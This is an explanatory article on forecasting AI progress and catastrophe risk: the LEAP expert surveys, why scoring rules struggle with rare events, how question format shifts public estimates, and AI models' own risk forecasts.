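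The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, panelists forecast the longest software tasks that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. The record was then 1.5 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters, which imply a doubling about every seven months. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported that Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, close to both year-end medians.

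Most errors in forecasting AI progress have been underestimates. Todd scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, and experts somewhat less. Leaders of AI companies had slightly overestimated it.

Forecasters who rely on precedent should therefore check whether the rate of change is a better guide than the current level. This helps them predict what AI will be able to do, but it helps much less with estimating the probability of a catastrophe, because there is no series of past AI catastrophes to extrapolate from and because even the best forecasters of AI capabilities might be wrong about whether people can keep control.

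### How many questions it takes to measure skill

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a track record can't show whether a forecaster overestimates the probability of very rare events. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%. F always gives the true probability. G does too, unless it is below 1%, in which case G gives 1%. If the true risk is one in a million, G's forecast is 10,000 times too high.

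This error hardly affects G's score. On an event with a true probability of 0.1% that doesn't happen, G loses about 0.009 points of logarithmic score by saying 1%. Averaged over all questions, including the 99% on which G gives the true probability, F's advantage per question is

$$\int_0^{0.01}\left[p\ln\frac{p}{0.01}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{0.99}\right]dp \approx 0.000025$$

Luck typically moves a forecaster's score by about 0.5 points per question, which is 20,000 times F's advantage per question. The noise in an average score shrinks only with the square root of the number of questions, so it takes roughly 20,000², or 400 million, questions before F's advantage is as large as the noise. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that the number needed is on the order of a hundred million, or a trillion with the Brier score.

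Most of the difficulty comes from giving F and G different questions. If they answered the same ones, luck would affect their scores equally wherever their forecasts agreed. By the same kind of calculation, around 100,000 questions would then be enough to be 95% confident that F would come out ahead. If every question had a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. A research program could ask that many, but they would have to be about things like rare storms or bank failures, and someone who is good at forecasting those may not be good at judging AI.

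Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that scoring rules push estimates up. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens gets an infinite penalty, so Narayanan and Kapoor think it is rational to choose the high end of one's range. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) presents this penalty as useful for anyone who cares about the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities. Someone who thinks 1% and 0.01% are equally plausible should say about 0.5%, the ordinary average, whether or not the forecast is scored.

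### Percentages and odds

The way a question is asked can change the answer far more than any argument in the tournament did. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, who gave a median 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, it showed people from the same sample examples of low probabilities, such as a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI, which is 600,000 times lower than 2%.

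Another example was the 1 in 10 million chance that a random newborn becomes president of the United States, so the median respondent rated human extinction this century as less likely than that. The follow-up changed the format and added examples at the same time, so we can't tell which had the larger effect. Asking for percentages may draw people toward answers between 1% and 99%, while examples with large denominators may draw them toward much smaller probabilities.

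A Forecasting Research Institute employee, commenting on the institute's announcement, expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, because most of the experts had already formed considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. Another commenter replied that even a thousandfold effect would matter. The public's figures are almost useless as evidence about the risk. The experts' 3% is probably more reliable, but it needs the same test.

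People can also misread what a survey measured. For LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists to predict how the panel would later judge which of several scenarios for AI progress had come true. A forecast that 20% of panelists will choose a scenario isn't the same as a 20% chance that the scenario happens. After readers objected to how the results were presented, the institute revised its report and its post, *Introducing LEAP*.

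### The expert panel in 2026

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about AI catastrophes, using the tournament's definition. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives separate medians for slow progress, in which AI remains a capable assistant, and for rapid progress, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The unconditional medians come from the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

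| AI catastrophe, experts' median | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| LEAP, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The 2026 figure for 2100 is less than half the 2022 figure, even though AI advanced faster than experts expected. The drop probably reflects a change in who was asked rather than experts becoming less worried. The 2022 tournament's organisers recruited its AI experts, about 30 people, partly from groups that work on existential risk, while LEAP draws on a wider range of computer scientists, economists and people in industry.

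Misjudging how fast AI will progress can lead someone to misjudge the risk. Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 20% chance and slow progress 80%. The panel's medians for the two scenarios then imply a 3.6% risk by 2100. If faster progress than they expected convinces them that the rapid scenario has a 60% chance, their estimate rises to 6.8%, even though their view of how dangerous each scenario is hasn't changed.

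Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, superforecasters raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040 more than experts did, by 0.39 points on a ten-point scale compared with 0.2. Superforecasters were now slightly more pessimistic than experts about smaller disasters. They gave a 70% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Experts gave it 62% and the public 35%.

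Dates for AGI are harder to interpret. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median in surveys of AI researchers moved from 2061, in a survey published in 2018, to 2047 in 2023. It leaves open whether researchers were responding to evidence or continuing an old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years away. The LEAP experts' median, assuming AGI arrives this century, was 2050, which was 24 years away when they gave it. Surveying the same people repeatedly should help distinguish evidence from habit, since dates given out of habit would get a year later every year.

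### Who answers, and what they have just heard

Headlines about expert opinion often depend on what counts as a catastrophe. The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) describes a survey of 272 experts who gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. That is more than 30 times the LEAP experts' 0.3% by 2030. But the Queensland survey covered 24 categories of risk and highlighted threats to finance, information technology and national security, so its catastrophes may involve far fewer deaths. LEAP's experts gave a one in four chance of the smaller kind of disaster by 2031, which suggests the two surveys may not disagree much.

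The highest estimates come from people who chose to attend a talk on the subject. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed people at Harvard who had come to hear Nate Soares present the case in his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, then Greg Kestin questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to a similar question was 5%.

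The rise looks larger than it was because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved up by one. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of the audience didn't change their answer. The question also included the assumption that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which the researchers' version did not.

Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised theirs and two lowered them. This difference may help explain why so few people changed their minds in the tournament, where most of the experts already had settled views. The newcomers may have learned good arguments, or they may have been responding to a persuasive speaker. The study had no comparison group, so it can't separate these explanations. Everyone knew from the book's title that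 Soares would argue for a high risk, so that alone shouldn't have changed anyone's estimate.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems have also begun to make these forecasts. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that AI systems now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute started publishing the median forecast of four leading models. Their median forecast for the chance of an AI catastrophe was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The figures for 2050 and 2100 were more than twice those of the LEAP experts. The four models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

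These models can answer thousands of questions, which makes them well suited to large tests of rare events that human forecasters would struggle to finish. So far, their record, like the superforecasters', comes from questions that resolve soon, so it doesn't show how well they forecast distant events. They were probably also trained on much of what people have written about AI risk, so agreement among four models is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent forecasters.
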